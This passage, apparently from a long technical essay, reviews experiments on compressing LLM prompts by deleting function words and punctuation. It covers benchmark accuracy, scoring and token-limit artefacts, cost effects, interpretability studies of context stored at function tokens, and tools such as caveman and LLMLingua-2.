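Taken at face value, the scores show that the two GPT models handle telegraphic questions fairly well and keywords badly. GPT-4o loses about 15 points when the function words are removed and another 52 when the adjectives, adverbs, pronouns and punctuation are removed too. GPT-5.4 loses 8 and then 41. It reasons before it answers, as does Grok 4.7, which did unusually well on the harder sentence pairs without nouns. The small models lose much more at the first step. The two Claude models improve slightly, which suggests that something is wrong with their scores on the unaltered questions.

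BoolQ shows more clearly what happens when a prompt no longer looks like a question. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on the clean version, then 74.1%, 35.7%, 5.7% and 0.0% on increasingly reduced versions. Random guessing between yes and no would score 50%, so wrong guesses alone can't explain a score of 5.7%. Most of those responses must have contained no yes or no that the scoring program could find.

One question asks whether "Harry Potter and the Escape from Gringotts" is a roller coaster ride. Only the "is" at the start makes it a yes-or-no question. The keyword rule keeps "is" because it is a verb, but the next filter deletes it. This leaves "harry potter escape gringotts roller coaster ride", which looks like a search query, and a sensible response would describe the ride without saying yes. A model that responds this way has failed to recover the task, but most people would fail too. GPT-4o already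 scored below 50% at the keyword level, where "is" survives. A likely reason is that the keyword rule removes all punctuation, so nothing separates the question from the passage.

### Why multiple-choice science loses more than arithmetic

Removing function words from ARC-Easy questions lowered GPT-5.4's score from 90.5% to 56.1%, a drop of 34 points, compared with 8 points on arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B each dropped 36 points on the same questions. These drops are strange because easy science questions don't seem to depend much on small words. For example, "Which tool should a student use to measure the mass of a rock?" becomes "Which tool student use measure mass rock?", and anyone who could answer the original could answer the shortened version.

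Some of the loss may come from the answer options, which are short and sometimes differ only in their function words. Without function words, "from the Sun to the Earth" differs from its reverse only in word order, and an option that begins with "no" becomes its opposite. GPT-4o-mini's responses changed more on HellaSwag, where the options are also similar to one another, than on open questions. But questions with such options seem unlikely to make up a third of ARC-Easy.

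The scoring is a better explanation. The program can easily find a number in a response to an arithmetic problem, however the model phrases it, but it counts a multiple-choice answer only if it can find the letter. A model has good reason to reply with a letter when it sees a well-formed question followed by four labelled options. If it sees a string of fragments instead, it may explain the science or name the right option in words, and the program may then find no answer. Some scores are too low to explain any other way. GPT-5.4 got 12.7% on ARC-Easy with only nouns and numbers left, about half the score expected from random guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.1% on the clean questions, also below chance, although it can answer 96.9% of them correctly when the instructions specify the form of the answer.

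The telegraphic rule may also remove the option labels, although Adeyemi and colleagues state that their tag rules keep them. The published rule makes no exception for labels, and a tagger could easily mistake the label "A" for the article "a", which the rule removes. That would leave one option in four without its letter.

GPT-5.4 may still have misunderstood the telegraphic science questions. Below-chance scores at the deeper levels show that missing answer letters are part of the problem there, but the 56.1% score could come from missing letters, wrong answers or both. The released records list the answer that the program extracted from each response, so anyone could count the telegraphic ARC-Easy responses without one to see how many letters were missing. Until someone does, the 34-point drop is weak evidence of lost understanding.

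### Longer responses and higher bills

Dropping function words to save money usually raised the cost in this experiment. Averaged over the five datasets, telegraphic prompts raised the cost per question by up to about 15%. On the worst dataset, the cost rose to 1.8 times the original, and to as much as 2.7 times with heavier deletion. The shorter prompts led to longer responses, and providers charge several times more for output tokens than for input tokens.

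Claude Haiku 4.5's results on CommonsenseQA show the arithmetic. The price was $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.8 | 170.3 | $914 |
| Telegraphic | 53.6 | 192.4 | $1,016 |
| Keyword | 40.7 | 180.9 | $945 |
| Nouns and numbers | 36.5 | 146.7 | $770 |

The telegraphic rule removed nine tokens per question, which saved $9 per million questions, but the responses grew by 22 tokens, which added about $110. Shortening the prompts could not have saved much, because reading them accounted for only 7% of the original bill.

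Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, give a formula for the break-even point.

 Let $I$ be the number of tokens in the full prompt, $O$ the number in the usual response, $r$ the share of the prompt that survives, and $\rho$ the price of a written token divided by the price of a read one. Shortening the prompt saves money only if the response grows by no more than the factor

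$$\epsilon_{\max} = 1 + \frac{(1 - r)\, I}{\rho\, O}$$

For Haiku's telegraphic prompts this is 1 + 9.2 / (5 × 170.3), or about 1.01. The responses could grow by 1% before the saving disappeared, but they grew by 13%. For a 3,000-token prompt cut in half, with a 200-token response, the same formula gives 2.5. Someone who shortens a long document is therefore much less likely to lose the saving than someone who shortens a one-line question. Adeyemi and colleagues' claim that shortening the input is "a strict lose-lose" is broader than results from exam questions can support.

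Johnson and Lee also ran a randomized trial, with different results. They took instructions that software agents had written for one another in a working system, shortened them to various degrees, and compared 358 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cutting the instructions to about half their length lowered the total cost by 27.9%, but cutting them to about a fifth raised it by 1.8%. The deeper cut made responses only 3% longer, so for the total cost to rise, the instructions must have accounted for just 1–2% of it. Nearly all of the 27.9% saving must therefore have come from shorter responses, which may have left out something important. Johnson and Lee measured how similar the responses were to the originals, which doesn't show whether the agents finished their work. Each arm also had only about 60 runs.

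Adeyemi and colleagues describe the longer responses as compensation for the shorter prompt. *Compression Method Matters* (Johnson, 2026) instead suggests that response length depends on whether the shortened prompt still states the task. Its experiment kept only the first 30% of each prompt's words. In MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the task comes in the middle of the prompt, so this left little more than "Write a Python function to solve". A DeepSeek model's responses grew to 56 times their usual length. On HumanEval, where the prompt opens with the name and inputs of the function to write, they grew to 5 times their usual length. GPT-4o-mini's response lengths were comparatively stable on both.

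Losing "how much" from Janet's problem is a milder case of the same thing. But the cut also removed the sentence "Only provide the code" from the MBPP prompts. Without that instruction, a model may give a long answer even if it can guess the task, which probably explains some of the growth on MBPP.

A small test at Defra, the British environment department, is consistent with these findings. *Token optimisation* reports that in early 2025 the department's AI team removed stopwords from ten GPT-4 prompts and got longer responses. The results improved when the team shortened only the material between the instructions and the final query. Ten prompts are too few to estimate the size of either effect, and the team measured only how closely the wording of the responses matched.

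### Clean scores that are too low

On clean prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 36.2% of the arithmetic problems right in the input half of CAVEWOMAN, but 97.1% of the same problems right in the output half. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4% and 95.1%, so both models can clearly do the arithmetic.

The two halves use different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The prompt in the input half is to answer the question "accurately and completely", and it doesn't specify a format. The prompt in the output half requires step-by-step reasoning and a last line that begins with "Answer:". The scoring program counts a response as wrong if it can't find an answer, so a correct solution in an unexpected form gets no credit. This also explains how deleting words could raise Claude's arithmetic score, since the deletions probably changed some responses into a form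 that the program could read.

The output half leaves the prompt intact and tells the model to respond in telegraphic style or in keywords. This reduced costs by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 on most of the hosted models, usually with little loss of accuracy. GPT-4o scored 93.4% on arithmetic when it responded in keywords, compared with 22.1% when the prompt was reduced to keywords. The comparison is unfair to the input half, however, because its prompts never asked for an answer line.

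Adeyemi and colleagues audited the extraction rate, the share of responses in which the program finds an answer. On clean prompts, the rate was below 95% in 45 of the 80 combinations of eight models, five datasets and two halves. The lowest rate was 3.7%, for Sonnet on CommonsenseQA in the input half. Sonnet's accuracy there was 1.0%, so only about a quarter of the answers the program found were right. With an answer line, Sonnet scored 88.2%, which suggests the program was sometimes picking up stray letters.

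A second problem with the shortened prompts is that the maximum response length fell with each level, from 400 tokens for clean prompts to 300, 200, 150 and 20. These limits suit the output half, where the model is instructed to be brief, but the input half used them without that instruction. Haiku's responses to the noun-and-number version of CommonsenseQA averaged 146.7 tokens under a limit of 150, so the limit must have cut off nearly all of them. At the fourth level, responses across all models averaged 19.8 tokens under a limit of 20. A model that explains before answering would be cut off before it reached its answer. The limits also account for the apparent cost savings at the deepest levels, because they force the model to stop writing.

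GPT-4o's arithmetic results suggest how much this matters. A separate program judged that 55% of its keyword responses agreed in meaning with its responses to the clean problems. About 90% of the clean responses were right, but only 22% of the keyword responses were marked correct. Even if every wrong clean response had a matching keyword response, more than a fifth of the keyword responses agreed with a correct solution and were still marked wrong. The judging program may have overlooked wrong numbers in some of these, and others may have hit the 200-token limit before reaching the right answer.

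### Which drops survive

A low clean score makes any comparison with it useless, so the table lists only results where the clean score without an answer line was at least 75% and within ten points of the same model's score with one. The retention figures are for telegraphic prompts and are calculated with chance set at 0% for arithmetic, 50% for yes-or-no questions and 25% for ARC-Easy.

| Model and dataset | Clean, with answer line (%) | Clean (%) | Telegraphic (%) | Retention (%) |
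|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arithmetic | 96.9 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 91.5 | 89.8 | 74.4 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, arithmetic | 82.4 | 77.4 | 46.8 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BoolQ | 85.7 | 82.9 | 77.2 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BoolQ | 89.7 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 83 |
| GPT-4o, BoolQ | 87.6 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BoolQ | 79.4 | 77.4 | 60.9 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4, ARC-Easy | 99.1 | 90.5 | 56.1 | 47 |

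On arithmetic and yes-or-no questions, the hosted models retained 77–91% of their performance and the small Qwen model 40–60%. These drops are probably real, because the clean scores are sound, the response limit fell only from 400 tokens to 300, and the telegraphic rule removes words such as "each" and "by" that some problems need. The size of the drops is less certain. Measured from the clean scores with an answer line, GPT-5.4's loss on arithmetic would be 14 points instead of 8, and GPT-4o's 17 instead of 15. If the program also missed more answers among the telegraphic responses, the true losses would be smaller.

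GPT-5.4's clean score on ARC-Easy passes the same test, but the test doesn't show whether the score dropped on telegraphic prompts because the responses were wrong or only because they lacked an answer letter. The clean scores on MMLU-STEM are unusable for all the hosted models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 32.1% without an answer line and 71.2% with one.

The evidence that reducing questions to keywords lowers accuracy is convincing, but the measured size of the drop isn't. GPT-4o scored 22.1% on arithmetic, but the prompts had lost both information and the question itself, the response limit was tighter, and the program may have missed some answers. Models did far better with only nouns and verbs on the simple, cue-free sentence pairs of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, but those prompts kept the question intact and listed the permitted answers. A fairer test of keyword prompts would leave the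 response limit unchanged and add one intact line stating what form the answer should take. Deleting words from the question and from the story separately would then show which deletion lowers accuracy.

### Which models took the test

The model labelled GPT-5.4 may be an older one. The list of endpoints, which records the exact version each request went to, gives a GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025. The identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also dated September 2025, although that model's system card is from 2026. A wrong label would affect any conclusion about how newer models compare with older ones, but not the comparison between clean and shortened prompts, since the same model answered both.

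All eight models have newer successors or rivals. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested some of these newer models, but never with a stripped instruction, so their results don't show whether a recent model would recognize "dollars does make day farmers market" as a question.

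## Function words and punctuation inside the model

A telegraphic prompt can lower accuracy because the deleted words carried meaning or because the text is unfamiliar to the model. Some researchers also suspect that a language model may use function words and punctuation marks to store information about the preceding text. If so, deleting a comma would lower accuracy even if a human reader didn't need it to understand the sentence.

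Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a state, which is a long list of numbers. A mechanism called attention updates each state with information from the states of earlier tokens. In the text "After the storm the ferry stopped, so Anna", the comma's state in the first layer represents little more than a comma. A few layers later, it may also contain information about the storm and the ferry, which the model can use to predict what Anna did. If the writer leaves out the comma, the model has to keep that information in the states of other tokens.

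### Rebuilding a text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text a single token's state contains. They ran a text through a model, picked one token and collected its states from all layers. A small trained network merged these into a single list of numbers, $e_i$. A second copy of the model, trained for the purpose, then tried to reconstruct everything that came before the token from $e_i$ alone. The score is

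$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}$ is the true preceding text. A low score means that the copy found the true text likely, so the token's state must have contained a lot of information about it.

On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners and punctuation marks had the lowest scores, and nouns had some of the highest. This held for several sizes of OPT, Phi and Llama models. In the ferry example, the state at the comma would probably reveal more about the earlier text than the state at "ferry".

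The absolute scores mean little, because the second copy is also a language model and can fill gaps with plausible guesses. Razzhigaev and colleagues note that the results may depend on how they built and trained the reconstruction system. The comparison between word classes is more trustworthy, since the same system reconstructed the text for every class. But the comparison shows only that the information is present, and a model may never use it.

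### Why context would collect at function words

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) offer an explanation in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*. A model learns by predicting the next token from its state at the current one. Hundreds of nouns may be possible after "the", and the model can narrow them down only by using all the preceding text. The token after "ferry" is often easy to predict, such as "to" or "was". Training should therefore push the model to gather context at function words in particular.

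They checked this by training two models from scratch and tracking the prediction loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. They counted the 122 most frequent tokens, which include punctuation marks, as function tokens. For the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, the loss was 4.27 for a content token that followed a function token and 3.08 for one that followed another content token. For function tokens, it was below 1.9 after either kind. A loss of 4.27 is equivalent to a choice among about 70 equally likely tokens, and 1.9 to a choice among six or seven. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) similarly reports that determiners, prepositions and punctuation become a model's top prediction in early layers, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so later.

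They also broke down the states of Gemma2-9B into about a million features, which are patterns of activity that often match a recognizable concept, such as Russia. In a middle layer, the ten most frequent tokens together activated 76% of the features, and the full stop alone activated 51%. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a feature counted if a token activated it even once in 5 million tokens of text, and the full stop occurs in every kind of context, so it has far more chances than a rare noun. A fairer count would use the same number of occurrences of every token.

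Changing a state directly gives better evidence that the model uses the information in it. Gemma normally answered "Japan" to the question "Where is Mount Fuji?". When Zhang and colleagues activated a "speak Chinese" feature only at the final line break of the prompt, the model gave the same answer in Chinese. Activating the "Russia" feature there instead made it answer "Russia". However, that line break is part of the fixed formatting that chat software puts around every message. Dropping articles and full stops doesn't remove it, so even a telegraphic prompt keeps at least one such position.

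### What deletion costs

Razzhigaev and colleagues also tested the effect of removing these tokens from the prompt. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the 4,000-token version of BABILong, which hides simple facts in long stretches of text from books and asks about them. In one condition, they instructed GPT-4o to remove stopwords and punctuation "only when their removal does not alter the meaning of the text". The table gives accuracy in percent.

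| Model | Clean | No articles | No punctuation | No stopwords | No stopwords or punctuation | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
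| **BABILong** | | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 38.9 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Accuracy fell in 39 of the 40 comparisons. Razzhigaev and colleagues see this as evidence that models store important context in "filler" tokens. The evidence that accuracy falls is convincing, but the pattern of the declines doesn't fit this explanation well.

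Deleting articles or punctuation did little damage on MMLU, though it should have done a lot given that determiners and punctuation had the best reconstruction scores. With chance set at 25%, the four models retained 92–95% of their above-chance performance without articles and 88–95% without punctuation, but only 63–73% without stopwords. Part of the difference must come from the number of words deleted, because a stopword list includes the articles and many other words. Some of those words carry meaning, such as prepositions and usually "not", so lost information could explain much of the drop without any theory about storage.

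GPT-4o's deletions are a fairer test because they should leave the meaning intact. They lowered MMLU scores by 2.4 points on average, compared with 6.2 for deleting all stopwords and punctuation. GPT-4o presumably also deleted fewer words, which would explain part of the difference. The remaining 2.4-point drop could come from the loss of information stored in the deleted tokens, but unfamiliar phrasing or occasional misjudgements by GPT-4o would explain it just as well.

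On the long texts of BABILong, GPT-4o's selective deletions reduced the performance of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly more than removing every stopword and punctuation mark did. None of the explanations based on storage, lost information or unfamiliar form predicts this result. The differences may be due to chance, or GPT-4o may have dropped or altered other text while copying out thousands of tokens.

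Removing punctuation did more harm on the long texts, lowering scores by 3.9 points on average on BABILong and 1.1 on MMLU. This fits the storage explanation, because a longer text gives a model more to store. It also fits the idea that full stops help a reader find information. Without them, a planted sentence like "Mary went to the kitchen" runs straight into the novel on either side of it.

All these models are small, and none is instruction-tuned. Their clean scores on MMLU are only 11 to 18 points above chance, so a one-point drop removes 6–9% of a model's lead over chance, and the table gives no margins of error. These results can't show how much missing commas would hurt a current assistant's performance.

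### Do models need what these tokens store?

If function words have a special role, removing them should do more harm than removing the same number of other words. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They picked a content word in a Wikipedia text and measured the probability a model assigned to it. Then they replaced all the articles, prepositions or punctuation marks in a stretch of up to about 100 tokens before that word and measured again. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content words.

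They repeated this for 20 or 21 text lengths. The table shows how often replacing the function tokens did more harm than the control.

| Replaced tokens | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Prepositions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Punctuation | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Only OPT's prepositions usually mattered more than content words, and prepositions carry some meaning themselves. Punctuation, which supposedly stores the most context, mattered least compared with content words. But content words are a demanding control. In GPT-2, replacing articles and prepositions did about as much harm as replacing content words, which is surprising if articles carry no meaning.

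The experiment also has a flaw that works against the storage explanation. Dangal and Shakya replaced each deleted token with a line break, which is itself one of the tokens where models seem to gather context. The replacement may therefore have removed only the word and left the storage in place. Estimates also differed by up to a factor of two between repeat runs with the same settings.

They also tried adding storage places by inserting commas between neighbouring content words. They describe the commas as beneficial, but in GPT-2 the commas only did less harm than random words. The probability of a target word 80 tokens away fell by 0.7 percentage points with the commas and by 2.9 with the random words. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the commas moved the target word up the ranking of likely words, but its probability hardly changed.

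Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *SepLLM* that punctuation can store information. A model normally keeps the states of all earlier tokens in memory while it generates text. *SepLLM* keeps only the states of the first few tokens, the most recent ones, and separators such as commas, full stops and line breaks. Llama-3-8B still did about as well on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K with less than half the memory. Either the remaining states held information from the discarded words, or the model didn't need that information. The second explanation is plausible because the prompts contained worked examples, and the recent tokens may have included most of the question.

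Even a clear result of this kind would not show that a model loses anything when its prompt is telegraphic. Chen and colleagues discarded the content words after the model had read them and could have stored their meaning at the separators. If a prompt has no separators, the model can gather context at other tokens from the start.

Models also differ in how much they depend on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to answer questions like "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the states of all full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time, and judged those states necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed. They also set everything except the punctuation to zero, and judged the punctuation sufficient if accuracy held up.

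Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of a DeepSeek model's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. GPT-2, the oldest and smallest of the three, therefore depended on punctuation most. In its last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient, but this may be partly because it comes at the end of the prompt, where a model of this type normally produces its answer. Any other token in that position might have mattered as much.

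### Training on stripped text

Another way to test whether models need function words is to train them on text without any, so that a drop in performance can't be due to the text's unfamiliar form.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, used this method for distant context. They trained models with GPT-2's design on Wikipedia articles. Each model saw 512 tokens of earlier text, altered in some way, followed by intact text whose words it had to predict. They then calculated the share of useful information that the alteration had removed:

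$$A = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Each $L$ is the average prediction loss of a model trained on that type of input, with the earlier text altered, complete or missing. $A$ is 0 if the altered text is as useful as the complete text, and 1 if it is useless.

Cutting the earlier text to nouns removed only 20% of the information usable for predicting the first 256 tokens after it (the paper's abstract gives a figure below 15%). Keeping the verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%. Shuffling all the words removed 41%, so word order contributed more than all the deleted function words. For later tokens, text cut to content words gave slightly better predictions than the complete text. O'Connor and Andreas suspect this is because the shorter text gave the model less opportunity to learn accidental details of its training articles.

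They then gave the same kinds of altered text to a model that had learned only from normal text, and deleting words now did considerable damage. The words were the same, so most of this damage must come from unfamiliar form. Unfamiliar form played a smaller part when BERT judged sentence pairs cut to nouns and verbs, where training on stripped text recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The difference makes sense because a model uses distant context mainly to predict which people and things are likely to come up again, and nouns are good for that, while judging whether one sentence contradicts another takes more detail.

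The experiment resembles a prompt in which a long, stripped document comes before an intact question. It is weak evidence about the effect of stripping the question, because the nearest text was always complete and could have provided all the storage the model needed. The distant text also had little to contribute even before it was stripped, since extending the context from 256 tokens to 768 lowered perplexity by only about 4%. O'Connor and Andreas warn that question answering might give very different results.

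*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* applies the same idea to whole languages. The study trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on about 76 million words of Wikipedia text, either in normal English or in one of six altered versions. The models were then tested on choosing the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him" and the same sentence ending in "himself", where guessing would score 50%. The test pairs had the same alterations as the training text.

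| Function words in the training text | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal English | brian thought that rebecca was criticizing him | 72.7 |
| Only five different ones | brian thought the rebecca will criticizing him | 70.9 |
| Ten invented words for each real one | brian thought blat rebecca wam criticizing him | 69.7 |
| Moved away from the edges of phrases | brian thought rebecca was that criticizing him | 69.7 |
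| Determined by the next word | brian thought albeit rebecca with criticizing him | 67.4 |
| Chosen at random | brian thought since rebecca until criticizing him | 67.0 |
| None | brian thought rebecca criticizing him | 60.7 |

The last model was trained only on a kind of telegraphic English, so the stripped test sentences matched the style of its training data. Its performance was still less than half as far above chance as that of the model trained on normal English. Even random function words gave better results than none, perhaps because they still marked where phrases began.

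The loss was uneven. On agreement between a pronoun and the noun it refers to, the model without function words scored 94.8%, the same as the normal model. On irregular verb forms, it fell from 89.7% to 59.1%, probably because its training text lacks "had" and "was". "He had hidden it" becomes "he hidden it", which appears alongside "he hid it", so the model can't learn that "he hidden it" is wrong.

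Removing function words from the test sentences hurt the model trained on normal English most. It did the least harm to the two models trained on languages where function words were random or determined by the next word. In those languages, function words are a poor guide to the structure around them, so relying on them would have helped the models little.

The paper also claims that normal English leads a model to develop a few attention heads, the components that carry out attention, that specialize in function words. The evidence for this claim is weaker. On average over three training runs, attention to function words was most concentrated in the models trained on normal English. But in one run, it was less concentrated in the normal-English model than in the models trained on three of the five altered languages in the comparison.

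Comparing deletion with masking gives the most direct evidence about storage. Masking leaves the function words in place but blocks all attention to and from them, so other tokens can't read any context stored there. If losing that context were the main problem, masking should hurt about as much as deletion. Deletion generally hurt more, so part of the damage came from the changed positions of the remaining words. A word that normally comes two places after a verb now comes right after it, which a model trained on normal English has rarely seen.

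The masking results varied considerably between training runs, and for two of the altered languages masking caused no reliable drop. The test sentences, such as "Brian thought that Rebecca was criticizing him", are also short and contain little to store, so storage could still matter in a prompt of several thousand tokens, where removing punctuation did the most harm.

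## Deleting words compared with rewriting the prompt

In April 2026 the developer Julius Brussee released *caveman*, an add-on that tells coding assistants to answer in clipped fragments. Its slogan is "why use many token when few do trick". The project page advertises about 75% fewer output tokens with "full technical accuracy", but the one-line description in ecosyste.ms (2026), a catalogue of open-source software, gives the saving as 65%.

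Other tools with the caveman label shorten the model's input. A companion tool in *caveman* shortens an assistant's stored notes, for a claimed saving of about 45% of input tokens. William Peltomäki's *Caveman Compression* strips the grammar from a text before it reaches a model.

Good results from asking a model for terse answers are not evidence that stripping words from the prompt works. When a user asks for a terse answer, the model still reads the complete prompt and controls what its reply leaves out. When a user strips the prompt, the model never receives the deleted words, including any it may have needed to interpret the request. In the exam-question experiments of Adeyemi and colleagues, terse answers usually reduced the cost and stripped questions usually increased it.

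The project's own cost figures are also inconclusive. A repost, codekk's *caveman*, gives results from November 2026 for a coding program that grew out of the add-on. Each solved task cost 21% less than with OpenAI's Codex and, within the margin of error, about the same as with Claude Code. These runs compare whole coding programs, so clipped language may account for much of the saving or none of it.

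*Caveman Compression* describes itself as "lossless" because it removes only what a model can reliably reconstruct. Its list of removable words includes "the" and "is", but also "therefore", "however" and "because". In its main example, "we should consider implementing an index on the frequently accessed columns" becomes "Add index to those columns". The whole passage shrinks from 70 tokens to 50, but the short version turns a suggestion into an order, so readers can't tell that the writer was only considering the index.

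### Can a model put the missing words back?

Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues tested this kind of reconstruction in 2024 with TRIM, in which a small model restored about four in five of the function words that a large model had left out of its answers. The small model's size made little difference, as four models with 0.14 to 1.5 billion parameters all scored 83–86% on F1, which combines the share of missing words restored with the share of insertions that were correct. Some of the remaining errors are harmless. For example, "I work from 9 to 5" and "I work 9 till 5" mean the same, but the difference lowers the restorer's score.

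That result holds only for the 25 most guessable words. In a preliminary trial, Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of 23 determiners and conjunctions to avoid, including "because", "unless" and "until", and the average number of these words per answer fell from 22.5 to 0.3. Without determiners and conjunctions, "Pay the deposit because the flat is damp" and "Pay the deposit unless the flat is damp" both become "Pay deposit flat is damp", so no restorer could determine which sentence was the original.

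In the main experiment, with the 25 guessable words, GPT-4o left about 9% of them in place. Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues think the model deliberately kept words that a reader could not have guessed, though it might have overlooked them. If they are right, a writer who knows the meaning can make exceptions that a fixed rule can't, which would be a reason to let a model rewrite a prompt instead of filtering it.

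### Word lists and tag rules

In a September 2026 study, Chokshi tested the limits of fixed rules using a program with eleven transformations that a user can switch on separately. Besides the stopword list and the "caveman" tag rule, they include deleting polite openings such as "I was wondering if you could", replacing phrases with abbreviations, reducing words to their dictionary forms and swapping long words for shorter synonyms. Another setting protects names, so that "The Hague" keeps its article.

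Chokshi's program removes polite openings and stopwords but keeps question words and question marks. It should therefore shorten "Could you please explain why the moon looks bigger when it is near the horizon?" to "explain why moon looks bigger when near horizon?"

GPT-4o-mini answered 1,242 English prompts, first in their full form and then with each of 15 combinations of these rules applied. The prompts came from chat logs, exam sets and a collection of written instructions. The table shows how much some of the rules shortened the prompts and how similar the responses were to those for the full prompts. A similarity of 1 means the responses had practically the same meaning.

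| Change to the prompt | Tokens removed (%) | Similarity of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing and punctuation tidied | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Words reduced to dictionary forms | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Articles and auxiliary verbs deleted | 12.2 | 0.91 |
| Stopwords deleted | 29.6 | 0.86 |
| "Caveman" tag rule | 35.2 | 0.85 |
| Long words swapped for synonyms | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| All transformations | 40.3 | 0.73 |

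Reducing words to their base forms, such as "running" to "run", barely shortens a prompt, but it changed the responses nearly as much as deleting every article and auxiliary verb. Tense and number are usually easy to guess from the rest of a prompt, so most of that change probably comes from the unfamiliar word forms, or from GPT-4o-mini wording its answer differently after any change to the prompt. A response similarity of 0.91 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the prompt.

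Replacing words with synonyms did more harm than deleting a third of the prompt. The program that chose the synonyms sometimes picked a word with a different meaning, such as "family" for "house". A reader has no reason to doubt a wrong word like this, whereas a deleted word leaves a gap that the reader can notice and fill.

Chokshi reports results by task for only one combination, which removes stopwords and padding and shortens some phrases. Chokshi gives no such breakdown for deleting only articles and auxiliary verbs, or for the "caveman" rule.

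| Task | Tokens removed (%) | Similarity of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 32.5 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 27.7 | 0.91 |
| Classification | 17.2 | 0.91 |
| Mathematics | 30.2 | 0.91 |
| General questions | 34.5 | 0.90 |
| Code | 26.3 | 0.88 |
| Closed questions | 28.0 | 0.86 |
| Factual multiple choice | 28.9 | 0.86 |
| Information extraction | 25.6 | 0.85 |
| Creative writing | 36.0 | 0.83 |
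| Choosing the likeliest continuation | 34.8 | 0.67 |

On this evidence, models can still do most everyday tasks when stopwords are deleted from the prompt, and clearly fail only at choosing between continuations. The low figure for creative writing is not a concern, because a model can write a different story that fits the request equally well.

The high figure for mathematics is weak evidence that the answers were correct, because a solution to the problem about Janet's ducks that ends in $26 instead of $18 would have nearly the same wording as the correct one. Chokshi writes that the model usually reached the same answer from the shorter prompt, but gives no accuracy figures. When Adeyemi and colleagues scored answers to such problems, GPT-4o's score fell by 15 points after a similar deletion.

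### A classifier that scores each token

LLMLingua-2 learns which tokens to delete. According to *Telegraph English* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 labelled the important tokens in transcripts of public meetings, and an encoder then learned to predict those labels. To shorten a new text, a user sets the share of tokens to keep, and the program deletes the tokens the encoder scores lowest. It can keep "for" in one sentence and delete it in the next, which a tag rule can't do. But it keeps the same share of a dense text as of a wordy one.

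When instructed to keep half of the duck problem, it shortened the second sentence to "eats three breakfast bakes muffins". This dropped the number "four", which the telegraphic rule would have kept because it never deletes numbers.

At this setting, the three models of Adeyemi and colleagues scored 20–35% on arithmetic and, without the option letters, 6–7% on ARC-Easy. The average over all three datasets was 15%, which implies roughly 11% on BoolQ, so the scoring program probably found no answer in many of those responses either. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how much the models understood.

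The result was very different at a milder setting, where LLMLingua-2 kept about 80% of the tokens (51 of the 64 in the duck problem). Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 66% of the arithmetic problems right, compared with 77% for the clean versions and 47% under the telegraphic rule, which leaves prompts of about the same length. The 19-point gap between the two methods is large, though Adeyemi and colleagues call them comparable. A likely reason for the gap is that the telegraphic rule deletes every "by", "to" and "each", while LLMLingua-2's classifier can keep some of them. Only one model was tested this way, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

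Arbuzov and colleagues tested LLMLingua-2 on long documents, which suit it better than exam questions, as the rival to their own method.

### Rewriting into a formal shorthand

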